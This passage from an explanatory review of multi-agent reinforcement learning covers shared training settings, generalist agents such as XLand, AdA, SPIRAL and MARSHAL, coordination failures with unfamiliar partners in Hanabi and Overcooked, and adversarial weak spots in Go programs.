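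A single schedule could therefore work in several categories if it started with strong regularisation and large steps and then reduced both. A lone agent would lose some time but could still approach a deterministic policy. MMD with a moving magnet has already used the same settings in four small zero-sum games. Nobody appears to have tested a shared schedule with neural networks across solo, cooperative and zero-sum problems. It would also be hard to choose how quickly to reduce the two settings, as it was in Stratego.

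### How much does an agent lose without tuning?

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how much untuned settings hurt performance in *offline* learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything for itself. They trained ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets from simulated robots, navigation tasks and Atari games, with as many as 200 combinations of settings for each algorithm and dataset.

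One experiment tested default settings for six of the algorithms on 25 environments that had played no part in choosing them. For each algorithm, the default for each numerical setting was its median value across the best 10% of training runs from each environment used to make the choice, pooled together. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the score of the policy that produced the recordings. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the results.

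| Settings | Score |
|---|---|
| Defaults from a standard software library | 0.47 |
| Defaults derived from other environments | 0.70 |
| Settings tuned for each environment | 0.93 |

Well-chosen shared settings thus gave half the benefit of full tuning, but still scored about a quarter lower than tuned ones. The medians worked because good values often overlapped between environments. The rest of the gap was harder to close because the most important setting changed between environments. The learning rate was the most important setting for every algorithm on Atari, but on robot and navigation tasks some other setting was more important for most algorithms.

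The choice of settings also affected results more than the random seed did in 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations. Researchers who repeat one configuration many times can therefore report a precise average and still misjudge the algorithm. Tuning even changed which algorithms performed best.

These results do not necessarily contradict DreamerV3's success, because Hafner and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with other methods, not with a version of DreamerV3 tuned for each task. *HarmonyDream* (2023) suggests DreamerV3 had room for improvement. Its method continually rebalances the parts of the world model's training signal, and adding it to DreamerV3 greatly improved results in Minecraft. Offline learning may also be unusually sensitive to settings, because the agent cannot discover its mistakes by acting.

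Omi and colleagues tested only solo problems, so it is uncertain how large the loss is in other categories. The loss may well be larger when the same settings have to work across categories, because a coefficient that suits a lone agent can make self-play diverge.

### Does automatic tuning count as one set?

DreamerV3 measures the range of returns and rescales its updates to match, so in a sense it tunes itself. It is still reasonable to say it uses one set of settings, because the percentiles and the coefficient of 0.0003 are the same in every task, and the program makes the adjustment within a single training run, using only experience it would have collected anyway. HarmonyDream's balancing counts as one set of settings for the same reason.

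A search over settings is different because each trial is a complete training run. Omi and colleagues found that 25 to 50 trials per algorithm and dataset were a good practical compromise. A programmer could automate such a search and use identical instructions for every problem, but a household robot that had to learn to load a dishwasher 50 times to choose a learning rate would save its owner little trouble. An evaluation of automatic tuning should therefore include the experience and computing time the tuner uses, as well as the decisions it saves.

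The controller in configurable mirror descent is between these cases, because it works within one run but needs extra trial updates. Tuning also takes more work in some categories than in others. In a solo task, a tuner can compare settings by the rewards the agent earns. In a zero-sum game, the average reward in self-play is zero however badly both sides play, so the tuner has to estimate exploitability instead.

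## Can one trained network handle every kind of problem?

DreamerV3 uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks but learns new weights for each one. A household robot built that way would need one network for the dishwasher, another for the sofa and a third for the card game. The strongest of the three claims is that a single network could handle all of these with the same weights.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy of such a network as

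$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$$

where $a_t$ is the next action, $g$ is the task and $h_t$ is the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far. Someone tells the agent its task, but the agent has to infer from the history what kind of environment it is in. Zhu considers only a lone agent. When other agents are present, their goals are part of what the network has to infer.

### XLand: training on generated games

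AlphaZero has to be trained separately on each game. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) introduced agents meant to overcome this limitation. The agents learned in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where two or three players walk around, carry objects and use gadgets. One gadget freezes an object for five seconds, and another returns an object or player to its starting place.

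In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), a program generates the tasks. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for every player, and a policy for each of the other players. The goals are built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A game lasts 900 time steps, or about two minutes, and a player earns one point for every step at which its goal is met.

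The players' interests depend on how their goals fit together. To measure this, the researchers list every combination of true and false relations and calculate

$$\text{cooperativeness} = \frac{\text{combinations that reward every player}}{\text{combinations that reward at least one player}}$$

Two players with identical goals have a cooperativeness of 1. In hide and seek, cooperativeness is 0 because one player wants to see the other, who wants to stay hidden. The generator is designed to spread values evenly between these extremes. Some of the other players never move, which effectively makes those problems solo.

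A game can have an intermediate cooperativeness value even when the players' interests don't conflict. Suppose one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to stand near a yellow pyramid. Of the four combinations of met and unmet goals, three reward at least one player and one rewards both, so the cooperativeness is 1/3. Neither goal interferes with the other, so the game is more like two separate solo problems than a prisoner's dilemma.

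At each step, the agent receives an image from its own viewpoint, a signal that shows whether it is holding something, and its goal in coded form. It does not see its reward or the other players' goals. A single network has to behave sensibly for any goal it is given.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so the system first runs each one ten times with the learning agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It keeps the task if the agent rarely scores high but reliably beats the random player, and the random player does badly. Under one example set of thresholds, a task would count as too hard unless the agent beat the random player by more than 2 points in all ten games. Without this selection, the score on the agents' weaker tasks fell by about 65%.

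In XLand, several agents train at the same time, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. When one agent clearly outperforms another, the system replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly alters the copy's settings. Because these settings change during training, XLand tests the claim about shared weights but not the claim about fixed settings.

The researchers repeated the process for five generations. Each new generation first imitated the previous generation's best agent, which also joined the pool of possible partners and opponents. The other players' policies were always fixed, so every task was formally a solo problem. This avoids the cycling of self-play but doesn't guarantee an equilibrium.

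### What the XLand agents could and could not do

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 1,678 new combinations of landscape and game, each with seven different sets of co-players. The agent scored at least one point in every task that a human could solve, but one point only requires achieving the goal for a single time step out of 900. Its median score was 112% of a reference score based on the best mixture of earlier agents, so it beat those agents on a typical task but was not necessarily close to optimal.

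The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. The agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900, at least 65% of what an optimal policy would earn. In hide and seek, it ran up a ramp and kept a platform between itself and the seeker. In capture the flag, it usually found its way to the opponent's base and back. These games were partly familiar to the agent, because it had practised goals such as "see the other player" against players with different goals.

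The agent often used methods that worked but were not the best available. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, each player scores for holding a coloured sphere unless the opponent holds the colour that beats it. One opponent always went for the yellow sphere, which purple beats. The agent stole the yellow sphere and held on to it, but never deliberately chose purple.

One hand-made game, based on Chicken, is a rare test of how such a network handles mixed motives. As training went on, the agent chose the collaborative option more often with a copy of itself, but it tended to dominate less trained versions. Stooke and colleagues suggest that collaboration may be harder with a less capable player. The result covers only one simple game.

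Some failures came from the limits of the training world. Training never included pits without an exit, so when a chasm separated the agent from its target, it walked in and got stuck. It could sometimes make one ramp out of a loose slab, but it failed when it needed several. In another task, another player followed the agent, which had to lead that player onto a particular floor. The agent never scored, because it did not experiment to learn how the other player would respond.

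The agent learned that last task with about 30 minutes of further training. On a selection of the hand-made tasks, the same kind of training raised its score from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while a new network trained for the same time reached only 9%. The shared network was therefore a very good starting point for learning new tasks. But retraining produced different weights for each task, so the 39% is the relevant score for judging whether one set of parameters can handle them all.

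### AdA: learning within an episode

A network with a memory can also adapt while its weights are frozen. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team developed this approach in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The team's agent, AdA, attempts the same task several times in a row. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so it can use what it discovers in the first attempt during the second. Unlike the earlier XLand agents, AdA also sees its most recent reward.

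The tasks include rules that the agent may have to discover. For example, a purple cube might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube when they come near each other. A wrong combination can use up an object the agent needs. AdA typically tried different combinations until it found one that worked, then repeated it more efficiently.

AdA, which was trained with one to six attempts per task, improved with extra attempts on more than 80% of new solo tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, its scores rose at least as steeply as those of most human players, although some players complained of lag. People did better on a few tasks, including one that required using one object to move another, which AdA rarely encountered in training.

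The team trained a separate network on a mixture of solo and two-player cooperative tasks. It improved with practice on almost 90% of new tasks, and pairs of copies learned to divide the work. In one task, they passed objects over a wall instead of each doing the whole job. Two copies also did far better than one copy paired with a player that acted at random.

This network handles solo and cooperative problems with one set of weights, but neither version of AdA was trained against opponents. In that respect AdA is narrower than its 2021 predecessor, though it adapts much better.

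### Generalist networks for solo games

Most other work on shared weights covers only solo tasks. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the main steps. In 2022, Gato used one network for Atari games, robot control and language. In the same year, a multi-game decision transformer learned 41 Atari games by predicting actions from past play and a desired score. Its developers tested it on five other games only after fine-tuning its weights on them.

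More recent networks, such as Game-TARS, SIMA 2 and NitroGen, learned from a wide range of video games. Luo and colleagues stress that mastering one game does not ensure transfer to another. A policy trained on an Atari game can fail even in a new mode of that game.

In one study from the survey, researchers trained 120 networks with different amounts and varieties of gameplay. The results suggest that the networks learned to use the controls early in training, which helped in many games, and that later gains came from knowledge of particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones.

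After reinforcement learning in the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail, a program called Gamer completed 80% and 84% of the checkpoints in two quests of the same game that it had not practised. In a separate test with unfamiliar browser games, a small network completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one game and 24 of 30 in another. Neither that network nor any rival method completed the second, longer task in any run.

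### Language models trained through self-play

A programmer can give a language model its task by writing the rules in the prompt. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model this way on three zero-sum games: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker, and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. The same weights played both sides, and the prompt specified the game and which player the model was. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move.

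Both sides update the same weights towards opposite results, which can make training unstable. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average of the results for each role in each game. If $R_p$ is the result for player $p$ and $b_{G,p}$ the average for that player in game $G$, every move by that player gets the credit

$$A = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Suppose the first player in Tic-Tac-Toe averages 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the second averages −0.4. Relative to these averages, a win by the first player counts as 0.6, and a win by the second, which is more surprising, counts as 1.4. A single average for both players would always be 0 in a zero-sum game and could not correct for the advantage of moving first. When the researchers removed the separate averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning and produced only moves.

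The main experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion weights that had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The table shows how often different models beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older general-purpose model, in the three training games and three new ones.

| Game | Base model | Instruction-tuned model, no game training | Trained on all three games |
|---|---|---|---|
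| Tic-Tac-Toe | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Simple Negotiation | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Snake (new) | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice (new) | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception (new) | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Self-play produced large gains over the base model, but some of the improvement may have come from learning to follow the rules and give legal answers, since the base model did worse than random play in Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn poker. The average gain over the instruction-tuned model in the new games was about 6 percentage points.

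Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) added cooperation in *MARSHAL*. They started with a version of Qwen3-4B that could already follow instructions and reason, and trained it on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. They then tested it on a harder game of each kind: Connect Four, Leduc poker and a larger version of Hanabi.

Hanabi players earn rewards during the game, scoring a point for each card they play successfully. MARSHAL therefore credits each turn only with the rewards from that turn onwards, then subtracts the average for that role. If a player's three turns earn 1, 0 and 1, the totals from each turn onwards are 2, 1 and 1. With an average of 1.5, the first turn gets a credit of 0.5 and the other two get −0.5 each. Training on the same three games with SPIRAL's rule, which gives every turn the same credit, lowered the score in small Hanabi from 54 to 25 out of 100.

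MARSHAL used the same learning rule and settings for all its networks, so it is a small test of all three claims at once, for zero-sum and cooperative games. The network trained on all three games improved on its starting point by 28.7% in Leduc poker and 22.9% in the larger version of Hanabi, two games it had not been trained on. The test has no team or mixed-motive games, and all six games are for two players.

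### Does practice at one kind of game hurt another?

Two tasks *interfere* when training on one makes a shared network worse at the other. Suppose that a prize lies in one of two boxes, and another player, who knows where it is, points to a box. A partner points to the right box and a rival to the wrong one. If the network follows the tip with probability $p$, it finds the prize with probability $p$ when playing with a partner and $1-p$ against a rival. When training mixes the two games equally and the network cannot tell them apart, its average success is

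$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is. One game pushes $p$ up and the other pushes it down by the same amount, so the network learns nothing.

Labeling each tip as coming from a partner or a rival solves the problem. Let $c$ be 1 for a partner and −1 for a rival, and let the log-odds of following the tip be $wc$, where $w$ is one of the network's weights. A larger $w$ makes the network follow partners more often and rivals less often. Training on either game now increases $w$, so practice at one improves play in the other.

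Real networks have billions of weights and are given a description of the task, so either effect is possible. MARSHAL provides a reasonably fair comparison because the shared network practised each game as much as the specialists did. In the table, 100 is optimal play and 0 is the worst result observed. The scores for competitive games average the results of playing first and second against search programs or near-equilibrium policies. For each new game, the specialist is the network trained on that game's simpler relative.

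| Game | Specialist | Trained on all three games | Trained on the two competitive games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 53.7 | 53.1 | 48.8 |
| Kuhn poker | 50.8 | 40.1 | 47.6 |
| Small Hanabi | 55.6 | 54.3 | 24.5 |
| Connect Four (new) | 22.8 | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Leduc poker (new) | 63.0 | 54.6 | 30.0 |
| Larger Hanabi (new) | 33.9 | 36.8 | 11.5 |

The shared network was about as good as the specialists in Tic-Tac-Toe and small Hanabi but clearly worse in both poker games. Cooperative training may partly explain the weaker result in Kuhn poker, where the network trained only on competitive games did better. But in Leduc poker, adding Hanabi to the training raised the score from 30 to 55, so the results show no sign that cooperative training generally harms competitive play.

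The last column is also uncertain evidence for Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that a network trained only on competitive games fails to learn cooperation. In small Hanabi, a network trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe scored 50.5 and one trained only on Kuhn poker scored 45.0, but one trained on both scored 24.5. It is hard to see why training on both would lower the score, unless results vary a lot between training runs.

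SPIRAL shows a similar mix of gains and losses. Compared with specialists trained for the same number of steps, its shared model was 5 percentage points better in Kuhn poker, 2 points worse in Tic-Tac-Toe and 6 points worse in Simple Negotiation. It may have done worse in those two games because its training was split among three. In an easier case, AdA did as well on its first attempt at a new task as a network trained only for single attempts.

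Narrow training caused the most severe damage. When Yuan and colleagues trained a network on Kuhn poker against a fixed equilibrium player instead of through self-play, it scored zero in all five other games. Training on a mixture of games may therefore help a network keep its existing skills, even if it somewhat lowers performance in each game.

### Does cooperative training help outside games?

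Yuan and colleagues also tested whether skills from games carry over to groups of language models that answer questions. They used the competitive set-up MAD, in which two copies of a model debate an answer before a judge, and the cooperative set-up AutoGen, in which the copies work on the answer together. The questions came from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Debate (MAD) | Collaboration (AutoGen) |
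|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 72.45% | 79.14% |
| Competitive games only | 75.24% | 80.34% |
| Competitive and cooperative games | 75.96% | 82.15% |

Training on competitive games alone did nearly as well in the debates but produced less than half of the gain in the collaborations. The researchers conclude that this kind of transfer requires cooperative games.

Their own results make that conclusion doubtful. More than half of the gap in AutoGen comes from one 30-question mathematics test, on which the two networks' scores differ by two questions. A network trained only on Kuhn poker averaged 81.54% in AutoGen, exactly the same as one trained only on Hanabi. These are also reasoning benchmarks, and all the copies are ultimately judged on whether the answer is correct, so a network that makes better arguments in both debate and collaboration may simply be better at mathematics.

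### General-purpose models without game training

A general-purpose language model can already use the same weights to attempt any problem that fits in a prompt, but its results vary widely between problems. Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size of their main one, before giving it any game training. On the same scale from 0 to 100, it scored 48 in Tic-Tac-Toe, 33 in Kuhn poker and 27 in small Hanabi. In the harder games, it scored 10 in Connect Four, 7 in Leduc poker and 5 in the larger Hanabi.

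Scores dropped in both competitive and cooperative games, so a game's difficulty seems to matter at least as much as its category. Self-play on the three simpler games raised the scores in the harder ones to 22, 54 and 37. The model was still much weaker than a modest specialist program. Its Connect Four opponents were tree searches with only 10 or 100 simulations, far fewer than AlphaZero's 800.

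Qwen3-8B is small by the standards of 2026, but much stronger models have a different weakness, which is that they can think too slowly for games that don't pause. Luo and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 points on four game benchmarks when the games paused while it was thinking. Gamer's much smaller network, trained on gameplay, averaged about 34. When the games kept running, GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell to 17.6, while that of Gamer's network fell only to 29.5.

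The newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which takes about 19 seconds per response, shows the same pattern. It beat a faster decision model in five of six types of game when the games were paused while it responded. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, and the faster model averaged 13.5. A 19-second delay is acceptable for a robot playing cards but too long for one carrying a sofa downstairs.

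Agents can get around this delay by writing programs. Four agents based on Gemini 4 Argon wrote 2,783 programs to control characters in Minecraft, and together they defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in about 27 hours. The agents shared a goal, so this is an impressive cooperative result, but it comes from a single run on the Easy setting. They also controlled the characters through a software library that handles much of the detail of movement, instead of using a mouse and keyboard.

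### Partner or rival?

In SPIRAL and MARSHAL, the prompt explains the rules, which determine whether the other player gains or loses when the model does well. A household robot will often not be given this information. If someone picks up a cup that the robot was about to wash, they may be helping, wanting a drink or teasing the robot. The robot has to infer which from the person's behaviour, as Zhu's formula implies.

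The game with two boxes shows how much memory can help. Suppose a partner points to the right box 80% of the time and a rival only 20% of the time, and that each kind of player is equally likely at first. A network without memory finds the prize half the time, however long it plays. After one correct tip, a network with memory can conclude that the other player is a partner with probability 0.8. Following the next tip then succeeds with probability

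$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

After two correct tips, the figure is 0.76, close to the maximum of 0.8. But a rival could give honest tips while little is at stake and mislead the network later, so honest tips don't prove that the tipster shares the network's interests.

The XLand agents had memory and faced this problem constantly, since they never saw the other players' goals. They often managed without solving it. For example, they learned to remove any player holding an object they needed, whatever that player intended. This works well against a rival, but it would also remove a partner who was bringing them the object. Their failure to lead a willing follower to the right floor suggests they had learned to react to other players without learning much about what those players wanted.

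Two players who know they are partners may still cooperate badly if they have learned different conventions. MARSHAL's Hanabi scores don't test this because, like those of Ataraxos, they come from copies of one network playing together. The best examples of teamwork in AdA also come from copies of one network.

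## Why do trained policies fail with unfamiliar partners and opponents?

*Cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs, is a harder test than play between copies of one network. The results depend heavily on whether the agents' interests agree or conflict.

### Why strangers are a bigger problem in cooperative games

If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, it makes no difference which one each training run finds. Suppose two programmers separately find exact equilibria of a game whose value to the first player is $v$. One programmer's policy for the first player earns at least $v$ against any opponent, and the other's policy for the second player holds any opponent to at most $v$. When these policies meet, the first player gets exactly $v$, and neither side can gain by changing its policy. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*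 (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) attributes self-play's success in zero-sum games to their having only one equilibrium, although many have several.

In cooperative games it can make all the difference. In the earlier coordination game, where players score by choosing the same side, two players from the same run matched 98.6% of the time because each chose the favoured side with probability 0.993. If one player comes from a run that settled on the left and the other from a run that settled on the right, they match only when exactly one of them departs from its habit. The probability of this is

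$$2 \times 0.993 \times 0.007 \approx 0.014$$

Each run found a nearly optimal joint policy, but players paired from different runs match only 1.4% of the time. Players choosing at random would match half the time.

A stranger's mistakes also help a program in a zero-sum game but hurt it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In the zero-sum game, the program picks a branch worth 3 against the best reply, but the human replies badly and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the program picks a branch where the right reply would earn both players 8, but the human chooses the other reply and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

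### Private codes in Hanabi

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much this matters in two-player Hanabi. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and random seed. The first method was SAD, then the leading learning method for the game. The other three combined SAD with one or both of two additions: training the network to predict whether each card in the agent's own hand was playable, and their new method, *Other-Play*.

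| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The SAD agents had developed private codes. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

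Other-Play prevents many such codes by relabelling the game at random during training. Renaming Hanabi's colours leaves the rules unchanged, so each agent sees its own random renaming in every game. A code that gives red a special meaning then fails, because one agent's red may be the other's blue. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged and $J$ is the expected score, the method looks for the policies that maximise

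$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \,\big]$$

In one example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn its payoff only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but strangers who do this match only one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-Play chooses the tenth lever because it is the only one that both players can identify from the rules alone.

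Some codes still work after the relabelling. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which doesn't depend on how the colours are named. The method also needs a programmer to list the game's symmetries.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games, although that agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed. Good cross-play scores can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent will play with people. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reported a similar drop in three-player Hanabi. Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 with copies of themselves and 17.36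 with agents from other runs, but only 12.18 in teams that included a bot trained to imitate human players.

Cross-play scores might also overstate how well a method works with unfamiliar partners, because all the agents come from the same code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training Other-Play agents with 22 variants of a PPO program in Yokai, a newer cooperative game. They discarded the 11 variants that played badly even with their training partners. In cross-play, agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, so the differences in code barely affected the scores. The study covers only one game and one training method, and all its agents used Other-Play.

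### Randomness as a cure for private codes

Ordinary PPO can sometimes avoid private codes without a list of symmetries. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that a larger entropy coefficient, the weight on PPO's bonus for unpredictability, can be enough.

In the coordination game with the earlier setting of $\alpha = 0.2$, any small shared lean towards one side grows. The convention a run adopts therefore depends on chance, and agents from different runs can be incompatible. With $\alpha$ above 0.5, the lean would shrink and every run would end at 50–50. All the agents would then be compatible, but they would match only half the time.

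The benefit of regularisation is clearer in a game with a safe option. In an example from Forkel and colleagues, two players earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if they choose one of each. If either chooses the third action, they earn 1. Self-play with little regularisation finds one of the two conventions worth 2, but a large group of such agents would average 0 in cross-play. Once the regularisation coefficient passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, every run gives the third action the highest probability. When each agent then always takes its most probable action, every pair earns 1.

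They proved that every cooperative game has such a threshold. Above it, training always leads to the same joint policy, which treats symmetric options alike. The proof covers tabular policies that follow the exact gradient. An earlier version also covered noisy updates of ordinary size, but they withdrew that part after finding an error. They still think the withdrawn claim is true.

The effect was large in Hanabi. The table shows average scores for independent PPO with the same network design throughout. The high coefficient was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

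| Players | With training partners, coefficient 0.01 | Cross-play, coefficient 0.01 | With training partners, high coefficient | Cross-play, high coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher setting beat every specialised method for coordinating with strangers, including the one that held the previous record of 24.30. With five players, a different network design raised the cross-play score to 23.59. Each figure comes from only four or five training runs, but the differences are far too large to be noise.

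This result bears on whether different kinds of problem can share settings, because in Hanabi, as in Rudolph and colleagues' zero-sum games, the usual defaults for solo problems were too low and a coefficient of 0.05 worked well. The match is partly a coincidence of scale, since a Hanabi game is worth up to 25 points and the zero-sum games at most 1. Still, a researcher who tuned PPO only on scores with training partners would have preferred the low coefficient in Hanabi and never noticed the problem with unfamiliar partners.

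High entropy fails when the best policy for strangers requires trust. In another example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. They score 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, but strangers haven't agreed on what the light means. She can also show Bob the pet, which loses 3 points, or end the game, which scores 1. Showing the pet scores 7 in total, and training with high entropy finds this solution. If showing the pet loses 8 points instead, it is still the best choice for strangers, because it scores 2 in total, against 1 for ending the game. But Bob acts so randomly during training that he often guesses wrong even after seeing the pet, so Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents were too random to learn to play well.

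### One Hanabi network for two to five players

A trained policy may also face an unfamiliar number of partners. Most Hanabi networks can't handle this, because they take a bit string of fixed length as input and choose from a fixed list of actions, and both the length and the list depend on the number of players. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, instead describe the situation in words, so an extra player only adds another hand to the description.

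Their agent, R3D2, uses a small language model to turn the situation and each possible action into lists of numbers, then combines the two lists to estimate the action's value. It can therefore evaluate any number of actions, including hints to a fourth or fifth player. The researchers trained one version on games with a fixed number of players and another on games with two to five players, with the same amount of training for each.

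The second version played all four forms of the game competitively with one set of weights. It was a better partner than the specialised version in five-player games but a worse one in two-player games. Agents trained with different numbers of players could also join the same team. Although R3D2 learned only through self-play, it scored nearly the same with agents from other training runs as with copies of itself. It also cooperated better with a rigid self-play agent than an Off-Belief Learning agent did.

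Sudhakar and colleagues attribute this to the wording. Renaming a colour changes a few words in the description but rearranges the string of bits, so a network that reads text may more easily treat the colours alike. But text alone was not enough, since a version that read the text but chose from a fixed list of actions did worse in cross-play. The agent's flexibility also slightly lowered its self-play scores.

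### New cooks and new kitchens

Overcooked tests coordination in time and space. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. They often need to use the same corridor or pot.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one model to imitate human play on half the recordings and a second model on the other half, and used the second in place of unfamiliar human partners. Agents trained through self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with the second model they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. Agents that trained with the first model did much better. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

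The self-play agents acted as if their partners would play the way they did. Suppose a soup is ready and both cooks could fetch a plate, but the human is better placed to fetch an onion. The agent heads for the plates, leaving the onion to the human. The human also goes for a plate, so they duplicate each other's work.

One response is to train an agent with many simulated partners. *Fictitious co-play* (FCP) does this with self-play agents from different runs and stages of training. Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen instead. In their method, *cross-environment cooperation* (CEC), an agent plays with a copy of itself in a new kitchen each time, made by a generator that can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> solvable kitchens. All the methods trained for 3 billion steps. The researchers kept the five standard kitchens out of CEC's training, whereas FCP and ordinary self-play trained on the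 kitchen in which they were tested.

CEC still did better than both in cross-play in the standard kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, FCP scored zero. Its agents had learned sequences such as "go to the third cell from the left", which stop working when the layout changes. Many private conventions also depend on details of the layout, which may explain why changing the kitchen during training also helps with new partners.

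Jha and colleagues also tested the agents with 80 people in the two hardest standard kitchens. CEC again scored higher than FCP, so training in varied kitchens helped more than training with FCP's varied partners. CEC scored lower than E3T, which had trained in those same kitchens with a partly random partner, but people found CEC more adaptable and less frustrating, and bumped into it less often.

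Combining the two kinds of variety proved difficult. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partners to the varied kitchens, the average cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. Zhang, Liang and colleagues succeeded in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) by training in two stages. They first trained a group of agents separately through self-play in varied kitchens. They then froze those agents' policies and trained a new agent to work with all of them, again in varied kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner's move.

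The results show that training in varied surroundings does not always remove private conventions. In a simple game where two agents must meet at one of two goals, CEC handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as the combined method. In Overcooked, 73 people scored significantly higher with the combined method than with CEC or four methods based on varied partners. The comparison did not include E3T, which scored best with people in the earlier study.

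### Superhuman programs with weak spots

Unfamiliar opponents can also make a policy fail, because the zero-sum guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and large programs come close to equilibrium at best. Self-play gives them little practice in positions they would never enter themselves, so an opponent may do well by steering towards those positions.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training an attacker to beat a fixed version of KataGo, a Go program in the style of AlphaZero. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring before KataGo detected the danger. Human experts learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help.

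In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences against the attack: training on hand-made examples of it, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of the same strategy. These failures can't be due to hidden information, because Go has none.

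As in Hanabi, the agent fails when it meets behaviour that was missing from its training. In a zero-sum game, a programmer can in principle remove this weakness by bringing the policy closer to equilibrium, without knowing anything about the opponent, but in a cooperative game even an exact equilibrium may fail with an unfamiliar partner.

### Safe play and adaptive play

An equilibrium policy doesn't need to adapt to be safe, because even an opponent who knows it perfectly can't exploit it. Ataraxos played Stratego with a fixed policy, which Pim Niemeijer could study between their games. According to Sokota and colleagues, Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program, but it would not have handicapped an exact equilibrium policy.

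But a safe policy can miss chances to exploit weak opponents. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium policy only breaks even against this player. Always playing paper wins 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average, but it would lose 1 per round if the opponent switched to always playing scissors.

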